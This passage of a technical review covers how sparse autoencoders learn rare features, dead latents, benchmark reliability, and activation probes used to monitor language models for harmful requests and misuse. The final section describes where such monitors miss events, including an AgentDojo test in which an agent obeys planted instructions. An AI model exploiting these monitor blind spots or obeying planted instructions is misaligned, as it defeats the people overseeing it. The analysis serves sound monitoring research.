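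None of these scores was designed for rare features. Korznikov and colleagues did examine rare latents in one comparison between trained SAEs and SAEs with random weights, using the image model CLIP. They selected latents that fired on fewer than 0.1% of images and inspected the images that activated them. In two of the four layers, some trained latents responded to clearer concepts than the random ones. In the other two, many trained latents were also ambiguous.

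### A larger synthetic benchmark

SynthSAEBench is a less crowded and more realistic synthetic data set. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's probe results, described earlier, come from it. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many of them form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can fire only if a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features that share a parent can't fire together, and some unrelated features tend to fire together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the feature directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

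In SynthSAEBench, a feature's firing frequency falls with the square root of its rank (Zipf's law with an exponent of 0.5), from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. The rarest feature thus fires on one input in 2,000, 500 times as often as a trigger that appears once in a million. An SAE trained on the recommended 200 million samples gets about 100,000 examples of it. Good results on the benchmark are therefore evidence only about moderately rare features.

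The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches what the earlier latents left unexplained. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, they explained the most variance, but their latents matched the true features poorly, both in direction and in when they fired. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data poorly but recovered the true features best.

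When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's explained variance went up while its feature recovery went down. The method seems to exploit accidental overlaps between features. When features overlap, one wrong latent can replace several right ones, which improves the reconstruction without bringing the latents closer to the features.

The design with the best reconstruction sometimes also has the best recovery. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and TopK was best in both. Matryoshka was last in both, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that it had the best recovery, even without the highest explained variance. The two groups used different training settings, which evidently matter as much as the design.

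### An audit of SAE benchmarks

Since explained variance is unreliable, developers compare SAEs on SAEBench, whose tests include probing, explanations and causal editing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of these tests by repeating them on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking the scores as SAEs trained, and comparing the scores with the true features of SynthSAEBench.

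*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) and *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) both did badly. In SCR, researchers train a probe on biased data, such as a set where all the doctors are men, and then try to remove the bias by switching off latents. In TPP, they switch off the latents that matter most to a probe for one class and check whether probes for other classes still work. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAE worse. SCR scores were also negatively correlated with the recovery of the true features when many latents were switched off. With 50 latents switched off, TPP was so noisy that its scores from five runs on the same SAE had a standard deviation of 23% of their mean.

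The most reliable test was sae-probes, a version of probing that averages over 113 classification tasks instead of the original five. Its standard deviation across runs was only 0.2% of the mean, but it still separated SAEs of the same design poorly. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

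Averaging over 113 tasks also makes progress on one rare feature hard to detect. If one task depended on such a feature and a new SAE raised the accuracy on it from 50% to 100%, the average would rise by 0.5/113 = 0.0044. That is barely above 0.004, which Chanin estimates is the smallest reliable difference between two single runs when the probe uses one latent.

When comparing SAEs with the true features, Chanin assumed that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, and used tasks about the other 12,288 as negative controls. An SAE whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most frequent features would receive a perfect score for recovery. This is a sensible way to test whether a benchmark ranks SAEs of limited size correctly, but it leaves the rarest three quarters of the features out of the definition of quality. The audit also couldn't check the explanation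 or causal editing tests against known features, because the synthetic activations have no accompanying text.

### Why rare features are learned slowly

The mathematics of training suggests that SAEs learn rare features late, if at all, which makes it a bigger problem when scores ignore these features.

Take an isolated feature with direction d that fires with frequency ρ and always has strength 1. Suppose one latent already fires at exactly the right times, but its direction w is wrong. Each time the feature fires, the squared error is |w − d|². The rest of the time it is zero. With the usual factor of ½, the average loss is therefore

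loss = ½ρ|w − d|²

and its gradient with respect to w is

gradient = ρ(w − d)

Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the error in w shrinks to e^(−ηρt) of its initial value after time t. Halving the error takes ln 2/(ηρ), which is inversely proportional to the feature's frequency ρ. If a feature that fires on 2% of inputs needs 10,000 steps, one that fires on one input in a million needs 200 million.

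Each occurrence of the rare feature contributes as much to the SAE's training as each occurrence of the common one. The rare feature's average contribution is small because the feature is absent from most inputs. In principle, a larger correction per occurrence could therefore make up for its rarity.

Vafaii and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole dictionary. Their theorem assumes that every activation is a sum of on-or-off latents' directions plus random noise of equal size in every dimension. It considers a single batch of data and treats the latents' activity on that batch as fixed while the directions change. Let Φ be the matrix of current directions, Φ* the best fit to the batch, and E the matrix that records how often each pair of latents is active together, with each latent's own frequency on the diagonal. Plain gradient descent then follows

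rate of change of Φ = −η(Φ − Φ*)E

The eigenvalues of E determine how fast different parts of the error shrink. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is at least the ratio of the highest frequency to the lowest, so the slowest part takes at least that many times as long to shrink as the fastest.

The remedy is the *natural gradient*, which rescales each update according to how much it changes the probabilities that the model assigns to data. A change to a rare latent's direction affects few inputs, so the method takes a larger step. If the activity that the model expects in advance matches the activity it infers from the batch, meaning that both give the same matrix E, and if all of E's eigenvalues are positive, the rescaling cancels E exactly:

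rate of change of Φ = −η(Φ − Φ*)

Every part of the error now shrinks at the same rate, regardless of frequency. If the two matrices match only approximately, the rates differ slightly.

If feature frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α, the most frequent of K features occurs K^α times as often as the least frequent. With 16,384 features and an exponent of 0.5, this ratio is √16,384 = 128, so under plain gradient descent the slowest direction takes at least 128 times as long as the fastest. The frequencies in SynthSAEBench span a wider range, from 0.4 to 0.0005. If the latents fired as often as the true features, the slowest direction would take at least 800 times as long as the fastest.

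Under similar simplifying assumptions, Vafaii and colleagues show that Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, reduces the minimum ratio from 128 to its square root, about 11.

The theorem is about how quickly the dictionary approaches the best fit to one batch. Rescaling the updates helps an SAE make full use of the examples in that batch, but a feature that doesn't occur there has no influence on the fit. A feature that fires once in a million inputs has a 0.2% chance of appearing in a batch of 2,048.

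### BeFOND

Vafaii and colleagues built a method called BeFOND around this correction. Unlike an ordinary SAE, BeFOND also has no encoder. It works out which latents are active through repeated steps in which overlapping latents compete. Once one latent accounts for part of the activations, the evidence for the latents that overlap with it gets weaker, just as a wet lawn is weaker evidence that the sprinkler was on if it has rained.

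The BeFOND test on SynthSAEBench used 16,384 latents, one for every feature, so a perfect score required finding the rare features too. *Rare F1* is the average F1 for the least frequent quarter of the features. In the table, "improved" training recipes include measures to keep latents from going dead. "Mean-field with Adam" also infers activity in repeated steps, but trains its dictionary with Adam.

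| Method | F1, all features | Rare F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| Matryoshka, improved | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.783 | 0.824 |
| JumpReLU, improved | 0.849 | 0.729 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.848 | 0.726 |
| BatchTopK, improved | 0.683 | 0.585 |
| Matryoshka | 0.546 | 0.405 |
| BatchTopK | 0.445 | 0.298 |
| JumpReLU | 0.326 | 0.187 |

BeFOND leads the other SAEs by a large margin and does almost as well on rare features as it does overall. When the researchers divided the features into fifths by frequency, BeFOND recovered more features and had a higher F1 than the other SAEs in every fifth. The improved recipes also helped in the rarest fifth.

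These results suggest that the standard methods' problems with features of this frequency are largely avoidable. The improved recipe more than doubled Matryoshka's Rare F1. Matching Pursuit recovered features poorly with 4,096 latents but did well once it had enough for all the features. Its F1 was then slightly higher for rare features than for all features together.

Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND with versions that used plain gradients. After 1,000 updates, BeFOND had a Rare F1 of 0.28, higher than the plain versions reached after 100,000. However, the researchers tuned each version separately, so the versions differed in more than the type of gradient. This makes it harder to tell how much of BeFOND's success comes from the frequency correction.

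Competition between latents also helps. In a smaller test with heavy overlap between features, it raised the average match between latents and features from 0.28 to 0.69. Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, also suggests that inference matters. Its main change is to how it infers the active latents, which it does separately for each input, not to how strongly rare features influence the dictionary. ConSDL recovered nearly all the features in all 16 of their data sets. Even in the most uneven of these, the rarest feature fired on roughly one input in 2,000, about the same as in SynthSAEBench.

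BeFOND also did well on activations from Gemma 2 2B. Trained with 524,288 latents on 50 million tokens, it averaged 78.9% accuracy on the 113 probing tasks using a single latent per task, compared with 77.4% for the best ordinary SAE trained on the same data. It scored 0.827 on causal editing, compared with 0.748. Chanin's audit had found these two tests to be among the most reliable (Chanin is also a co-author of the BeFOND paper). But both tests average over mostly common concepts, so they provide little evidence about rare features.

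BeFOND's main drawback is that it needs more computation. It takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data. With 524,288 latents, training on a million tokens took 989 seconds on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 70 seconds for BatchTopK. After training, BeFOND also needs several steps to process each new input, while an ordinary SAE needs only one.

Vafaii and colleagues point out that BeFOND needs far less data in return. After about 6 million tokens, it matched the probing accuracy of an SAE trained on 8 billion, taken from Google's public Gemma Scope collection. But BatchTopK reached the same accuracy, 77.3%, with only 50 million tokens. Probing accuracy apparently stops improving long before 8 billion tokens, so it can't measure what an SAE learns from the remaining text.

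An SAE may need the extra text to learn very rare features. A feature that fires on one token in 12 million, close to the threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE, would appear about four times in 50 million tokens and nearly 700 times in 8 billion. Even with a perfect frequency correction, an SAE trained on the smaller sample would have only about four examples to learn from, unless researchers chose text that contained more.

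## Dead and almost-dead latents

If an SAE learns a very rare feature, the latent that represents it will be inactive on almost all text. Researchers look for latents that have stopped firing, treat them as wasted capacity, and often reset or retrain them. Some of these latents may represent real but rare features, though many represent nothing.

### How long a latent can stay silent

A latent counts as *dead* if it has not fired within a chosen window of data. Suppose it fires on a share p of tokens, and each firing is independent of the others. The chance that it stays silent for N tokens is

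(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

The most common window for counting a latent as dead is 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of this size for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, adopted their definition for SAEs on OpenAI's models. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) still uses it. Bricken and colleagues had used a longer window of 12,500 training steps with 8,192 activations each, or about 102 million activations. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used a shorter window of 5 million activations, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 1 million samples to count dead latents in SynthSAEBench. The table shows how likely a latent is to count as dead.

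| Window | Fires once in 1 million | Once in 10 million | Once in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 million | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| 102 million | almost 0% | 0.004% | 36% |

Some researchers set the window in training steps. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral. With batches of 4,096 tokens, 100 steps would cover about 410,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would then count as dead 66% of the time.

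Real firings also come in clusters. If a latent fires on 20 tokens in one document and then not again for 20 million tokens, it fires on average once per million tokens. But a continuous stretch of 10 million tokens has about a 61% chance of containing none of its firings, compared with 0.005% if the firings were spread out. Bricken and colleagues shuffled tokens from many documents together, which largely avoids this problem.

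A token window for labeling latents dead does no damage if researchers only use it to describe a finished SAE. Templeton and colleagues applied theirs at the end of training, and anyone with access to the SAE could run it on a billion more tokens to see which of the 22 million dead latents fire. During training, however, researchers often use the same label to choose which latents to change.

### How latents die

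A latent fires only if its encoder gives it a positive score. In a TopK SAE, the score must also be among the k highest for that input. A latent that doesn't fire on an input has no effect on the reconstruction, so the ordinary training loss gives no signal to change its encoder. A latent that fires on no input therefore stays dead until something else in the SAE changes.

The sparsity penalty is one cause of dead latents. If a latent's direction is not yet useful, the latent only adds to the loss when it fires, so training pushes its activations towards zero. Bricken and colleagues also mention high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training as causes.

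A latent for a rare feature, by contrast, is silent because its feature is absent. When the feature appears, the latent fires and receives a useful correction. A count of dead latents doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Dead latents become more common as dictionaries grow, as they did in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents. That left about 15 million alive, compared with 12 million in Anthropic's largest SAE, which had twice as many latents in total.

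### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by *resampling* them, or giving them new starting directions. They did this after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of their million training steps. Each time, they measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs and drew one input for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the input's loss. They then pointed the latent in that input's direction and gave it small encoder weights so that it would fire only weakly at first.

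This can help a rare feature that has no latent, because inputs that contain it tend to have a high loss. An input with three times the usual loss is nine times as likely to be drawn as a typical one. But it is one of more than 800,000 inputs, so even with 10,000 latents to reassign, the chance of drawing it is only about 10%.

Resampling also erases what the latent represented before. A latent that fires once in 100 million activations has a 36% chance of failing each check and an 83% chance of failing at least one of the four. The loss is probably small this early in training, since the SAE has seen only about 820 million activations by the last check and the feature has appeared about eight times. A latent that learned a rare feature during the remaining 900,000 steps was not resampled. Resampling would do more harm if it continued until the end of training or used a shorter window.

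### Auxiliary losses

Gao and colleagues used an *auxiliary loss* instead. They treat a latent as dead if it has not fired on the last 10 million tokens. For every token, they use the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error that the ordinary latents leave behind. They add the squared difference between this error and its reconstruction to the training loss, usually with a weight of 1/32. This gives dead latents a training signal that moves them towards something the other latents miss.

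The risk to rare features is more gradual than with resampling. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would count as dead for about 90% of the training run. The GPT-4 SAE ended with more than a million dead latents. If these shared the 512 places in the auxiliary reconstruction equally, each would be used roughly 40,000 times for every time a feature this rare appeared. Nearly all of those updates would pull the latent towards errors unrelated to its feature.

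How much this matters depends on why the latent is inactive. The auxiliary loss normally excludes negative scores, so it doesn't affect a latent whose score is below zero whenever its feature is absent. But in a TopK SAE, a latent can have a positive score and still be inactive because other scores are higher, and the auxiliary loss can affect these latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduce the weight of the auxiliary loss when few latents are dead. The reduction probably protects rare latents less than it seems, because the Adam optimiser adjusts each parameter's updates to the recent size of its gradients. If the auxiliary loss is a latent's only source of gradients, shrinking them all hardly changes the updates.

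Revival may help moderately rare features. Vafaii and colleagues got better results on SynthSAEBench with improved recipes, which included resampling for two SAE designs. But the recipes also changed the learning rate and sparsity, so revival may not explain all of the improvement. Even the rarest feature in that data fires far too often for a latent tracking it to look dead.

### Better starting points

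Initialisation is safer for rare features because it doesn't depend on a window. Gao and colleagues start each latent's encoder parallel to its decoder direction, so the latent first responds to the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Anthropic's April 2024 update describes the same method, along with a sparsity penalty that rises from zero over the first 5% of training, so that latents can become useful before the penalty is strong enough to keep them inactive. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, so the researchers stopped resampling.

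A month later, Templeton and colleagues reported using the recipe to train SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, but most of the latents in the largest one still died.

The April update also suggests that resampling "low value" latents might reduce the loss further. This would be a bad rule for rare features because their latents barely affect the average loss, so it could remove a latent that had just fired.

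### Latents that never had a chance

Many dead latents are unrelated to rare features. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on a range of models. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules.

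They traced the difference to the models' average activations. At the start of training, a latent's score is

score = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where w is the latent's encoder direction, x is the activations for one input, and μ is the average over all inputs. The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on what the input contains. In some models, a few entries of the activations are large and nearly constant. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that entry starts with a score of −10 and never fires, while a latent with a weight of +0.01 fires on everything.

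Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of the average divided by the overall size of the variation around it. For a random initial direction, the chance that the score is never positive is

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C depends only on the number of test samples. With 100,000 samples, C is 4.26. The formula gives 0.001% for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 15, roughly AlphaFold3's value. With 10 million samples, C rises to 5.2, but the figure for γ = 15 only falls to 36%. A longer window would therefore rescue very few of these latents.

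Further latents die in TopK SAEs because the same few always have the top k scores. On AlphaFold3, 98% of latents were dead before training began. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the initial share of latents that were never in the top k, and 0.82 with the share whose scores were never positive.

An SAE can learn to subtract the average, but it does so slowly. In synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. The auxiliary loss helps little here because it excludes latents with negative scores. Starting with the average already subtracted works much better. For AlphaFold3, it reduced the share of latents dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

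Centring also improved the surviving latents. On the protein model ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured only 73.

For Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, about 58% of latents remained dead after training even with centring. Four of the model's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so latents that point in other directions have scores that vary too little for them to be selected. Whitening the activations, which evens out the variance, solved the problem. A latent can therefore die because its direction has low variance, even if the feature occurs often.

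Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents for every language model they tried. Outliers may therefore explain few of the dead latents in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, although that SAE was far larger than theirs.

### Rare latents that match no feature

A latent that fires very rarely may be just as useless as a dead one. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how often their latents fired, they found two clusters of latents in many of the SAEs. In one example, latents in the more frequent cluster fired on around one token in 100,000, and those in the rarer cluster on around one in 10 million. Almost all the latents they looked at in the more frequent clusters were interpretable, and almost none in the rarer ones were. Longer training killed more of the rare latents, and they concluded that the rarer cluster was probably an artefact of training.

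Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and described the results in a comment published with the original paper. He found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These rarely firing latents had nearly the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Latents for different rare features should fire on different inputs.

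The same direction appeared when Nanda trained another SAE from a different random seed, which suggested that it reflected something real in the language model. But Nanda could not work out what it meant. When Nanda forced a new SAE to avoid that direction, another cluster of ultra-rare latents formed around a different direction.

Templeton, Batson and Henighan proposed an explanation in Anthropic's February 2024 update. The ultra-rare latents put almost all of their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active throughout the data. The SAE subtracts a learned constant from its input, and for these neurons the result is nearly the same on every token. A weight of the opposite sign therefore lowers a latent's score on every token, which helps to stop it from firing. In this account, the latents never learned a useful direction, and the sparsity penalty was still pushing their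 activations towards zero. Their shared direction reflects properties of the model's neurons and doesn't represent a concept.

SynthSAEBench provides clearer evidence because its features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that some BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had many "dead" latents when limited to about 15 active latents per sample. These latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to show up in the window. They can't be faithful detectors of rare features, since even the rarest feature in the data fires about 500 times in a million samples. The researchers suggest that training had settled on a poor solution.

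Real features can be just as rare as these artefacts. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, concepts began to have their own latents at a frequency of about one token in 10 million. Removing every latent below this frequency would eliminate most of Bricken and colleagues' artefacts, but it could also eliminate the latents for some of the rarest concepts in the larger SAE.

### Telling rare features from artefacts

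The most direct check is to read the text on which a latent fires and see whether the examples have something in common. For a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens, finding 20 examples requires about 200 million tokens.

Another check uses only the SAE's weights. Suppose the activations contain a single feature with strength c and direction d, and a latent with encoder direction e and decoder direction d reconstructs it perfectly. The latent's activation, e · cd, must equal c, so e · d must be 1. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, call e · d the *alignment score*. In all the modern SAE designs they examined, they found one group of well-aligned latents and another with scores near zero.

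The score correlated at 0.65 with how closely a latent matched one in another SAE, but at only 0.32 with automated interpretability scores, so it is a useful warning sign but not enough reason to delete a latent. Bricken and colleagues combined the same product with a latent's bias and firing frequency. In some large SAEs, using all three measures separated the two clusters, which overlapped when plotted by frequency alone.

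Some newer training methods make this check less useful. Brzozowski and Chung's own method, aligned training, forces the score to be exactly 1 for every latent, so the score can no longer identify artefacts. The method did reduce the share of dead latents from about 20% to near zero in standard SAEs with 4,096 latents, without needing resampling or an auxiliary loss. The score can also be misleading when an SAE's encoders start parallel to its decoders, because a latent may have a high score before it has learned anything.

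Comparing the decoder directions of SAEs trained from different random seeds can also help distinguish real features from artefacts. In Nanda's replication, the encoder direction of the artefacts reappeared with a new seed, but their decoder directions were indistinguishable from random. A latent for a real feature should have a counterpart in the second SAE with a similar decoder direction. Finding a counterpart is stronger evidence than not finding one, since the second SAE may not have learned the same rare feature.

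Researchers can also test a latent by continuing the training. The penalty should make a useless latent fire less and less, whereas the firing rate of a latent for a real feature should settle near that feature's frequency. This test is slow for the rarest latents because they change little between firings.

### The share of dead latents as a score

Developers often report the share of dead latents as a measure of SAE quality. Zhang and Wang include "no dead units" among their five criteria for a good dictionary, because unused latents suggest that the dictionary has more entries than there are concepts to represent.

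Counting dead latents can penalise an SAE for finding rare features. Suppose a developer adds a million latents to an SAE, and each one represents a real feature that fires once in 100 million tokens. About 900,000 of them would not fire in a window of 10 million tokens, so they would count as dead. If the new latents were duplicates of common ones instead, none would count as dead.

A low share of dead latents doesn't guarantee good latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs never had dead latents on SynthSAEBench, yet with 4,096 latents they matched the true features poorly. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with a design that scores latents by cosine similarity. With an auxiliary loss, both designs had almost no dead latents and nearly the same explained variance, but the cosine design did 14.6% better on a probing test. Without the auxiliary loss, 54 to 69% of the ordinary SAEs'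 latents were dead on Gemma 2 2B, compared with at most 0.1% for the cosine design.

### Latents that fire very often

*Dense* latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, also arouse suspicion. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) found that latents active on more than 10% of tokens made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, even in the least sparse SAEs. Because they fire so often, they still account for a disproportionate share of the activity.

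There are good reasons to be wary of high-frequency latents. Anthropic's February 2024 update describes an alternative sparsity penalty that improved reconstruction but made the latents much harder to interpret. The researchers traced the problem to an increase in high-frequency ones and put the method aside.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) found that many dense latents have a clear function. Some track a token's position or part of speech, while others help regulate how certain the model is about the next token. Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a direction along which the activations vary both ways. One of the two may be active on most tokens.

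Sun and Stolfo then removed the dense latents' directions from the activations and trained new SAEs. Far fewer dense latents formed, which suggests that the originals had represented something in the model. Nanda ran a similar experiment on ultra-rare latents and got the opposite result. A new cluster formed as soon as the SAE could no longer use the old direction.

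## Probes for rare events

An SAE can easily fail to learn a latent for a rare feature. A probe avoids this problem because researchers choose its target in advance. Probes also need little extra compute, since they reuse activations the model has already computed. Developers therefore use them to monitor language models for harmful requests, deception and other misuse. These events are usually rare, however, and a probe for a rare event can have excellent scores even when almost all of its alarms are false.

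### Ten harmful cases in a million

Suppose a model handles a million requests, ten of which are harmful, and a probe for harmful requests has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The probe catches nine of the ten harmful requests, but it also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 10,000. Its precision is 9/10,009, or 0.09%, so a reviewer would have to read about 1,100 flagged requests to find each harmful one.

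Accuracy ranks this probe below one that never fires. This probe is right about 99.0% of the time. A probe that never fires misses all ten events but makes no other mistakes, so it is 99.999% accurate.

Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give the general formula. If p is the base rate,

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

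For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%, or one false alarm per 111,000 harmless requests. That is about 1,100 times lower than 1%.

The probe can still serve as a first filter, with a slower but more accurate classifier checking its alarms. Sending 10,000 harmless requests to a second classifier may be acceptable, even though blocking 10,000 users probably isn't. If the second classifier kept all nine harmful requests and dismissed 99% of the false alarms, about 109 alarms would remain, and 8% of them would be correct.

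### Why AUC cannot reveal the problem

Researchers most often report a probe's AUC. AUC compares random pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so it doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal variance for harmful and harmless requests, a recall of 90% at a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to an AUC of 0.995. The table shows the same probe at different base rates.

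| Base rate | AUC | Precision | Accuracy of a probe that never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.995 | 98.9% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.995 | 47.6% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.995 | 0.09% | 99.999% |

AUC also covers thresholds that nobody would use. It equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% contributes at most 0.01. A probe could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUC of 0.99.

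Some statisticians object to blaming AUC, also called AUROC, for this. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) sees "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" for rare events, because it measures only how well a model separates the two groups. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) adds that anyone interested in recall should measure it directly. Both points are fair, but a probe that ranks examples well enough to get a high AUC can still be unusable as an alarm.

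### Recall at a low false positive rate and the precision-recall curve

One alternative is *recall at a fixed false positive rate*. The researcher sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of harmless cases exceed it, then measures the share of harmful cases above it. This shows how much the probe catches at a workload the operator can handle. Like AUC, it doesn't depend on the base rate, so the operator still needs the formula above to calculate precision.

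The *precision-recall curve* does include the base rate. It plots precision against recall for every possible threshold. For the probe with normally distributed scores and ten harmful requests in a million, three points on the curve are:

| Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 4 | 32% |
| 5 of 10 | 154 | 3% |
| 9 of 10 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

This curve shows that an operator who can review only a few hundred alarms can use the probe to catch about half of the harmful requests. The area under the curve, which is the average precision over all levels of recall, is about 0.17. It would be above 0.99 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in medical imaging, has a similar example, in which a simulated classifier for a rare class has an ROC AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of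 0.32.

A detector that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the base rate, so average precision is not comparable between test sets with different base rates. *Resolving power* (2023) also notes that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when the sample is small and positives are scarce, which is when researchers most want to use it. If one probe has higher recall than another at every false positive rate, the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves both rank it first. The two areas can disagree only when one probe is better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones, and the precision-recall area then favours the probe that is better at low rates.

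### What probes catch within an alarm budget

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, October 2026) measured the difference between ranking and alarms on four monitoring tasks. For each task, Gao chose a threshold using one set of harmless cases, aiming for 95% confidence that no more than 5% of new harmless cases would exceed it, and then applied it to separate test data. For the task of recognising high-stakes user messages, Gao compared a classifier that used only the words of the message, a probe on the model's activations, and a combination of the two.

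| Monitor | AUC | Recall at the 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.940 | 0.38 |
| Activations only | 0.945 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.957 | 0.64 |

The best monitor had an AUC of 0.957 but missed more than a third of the high-stakes messages. AUC also understated how much the activations helped. Using them with the words, instead of the words alone, raised AUC by less than 0.02 but recall by 26 percentage points.

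The probe reached its recall of 0.64 with a false positive rate of only 0.7% on the test data, well below the 5% allowed. Gao had only 69 harmless cases for choosing the threshold, so only a threshold at the highest score among them could give the required confidence. A larger calibration set would have allowed a lower threshold and probably a higher recall. On a second task, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, Gao had 372 harmless cases. The combined monitor had a recall of 0.72 and a false positive rate of 2.4%, with an AUC of 0.935.

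The third task used AgentDojo, a test in which an agent reads text containing planted instructions and may carry them out. Gao ran each case ten times. A probe on activations averaged over the whole request had an AUC of 0.922 across individual runs, but at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions at least once. Gao's main probe, which read only the last token, exceeded a 10% budget, with false alarms in 18.7% of the cases that had a safe run. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, a rate that high would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so the distributions probably differed.

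Counting over ten runs makes the test stricter. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Gao intended the ten runs as a stress test, not an estimate of ordinary use. But the same arithmetic applies to any monitor that checks a long session many times, so a false positive rate means little without its unit, such as a token, a message or a session.

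Selecting monitors by AUC can lead to the wrong choice. In an exploratory experiment on the refusal task, Gao trained a probe to do well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% budget rose from 0.778 to 0.811, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced recall from 0.719 to 0.574, so this kind of training is not reliable.

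### Detecting cyber misuse

With enough labelled data, a probe can do much better. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network on the activations of Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI. The probe scores every token and keeps a running memory of the session. They trained it on more than a million chunks of agent sessions. Each chunk contained one request, action or explanation, and a language model had labelled it harmful or harmless. The results, from November 2026, are among the strongest for any probe of this kind. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data. A monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%.

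The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the test data. This rate is tolerable there because 2,828 sessions, or 45% of the total, contained harmful chunks, while the 3,454 harmless sessions produced about 190 false alarms. If only ten sessions in a million were harmful, the same rate would produce about 54,000 false alarms, and precision would be at most 0.02% even if the probe caught all ten.

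However, the harmless sessions in this data were difficult ones, and many dealt with cybersecurity. Alfano and colleagues also ran the probe on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. It flagged 0.56% of them at the same threshold and 0.09% at a stricter one, set for 1% of the validation sessions. In a million ordinary sessions, these rates would produce about 5,600 and 900 false alarms. At the same threshold, the false positive rate differed by a factor of ten between the two sets of harmless sessions, so an operator needs to measure it on the traffic the probe will monitor.

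The labels also make the task somewhat easier than real use. The judging model answered a series of questions about each chunk, and the researchers left the chunk unlabelled if the model's possible answers led to different verdicts. These chunks don't count towards the results, although they are probably the ones a monitor is most likely to get wrong.

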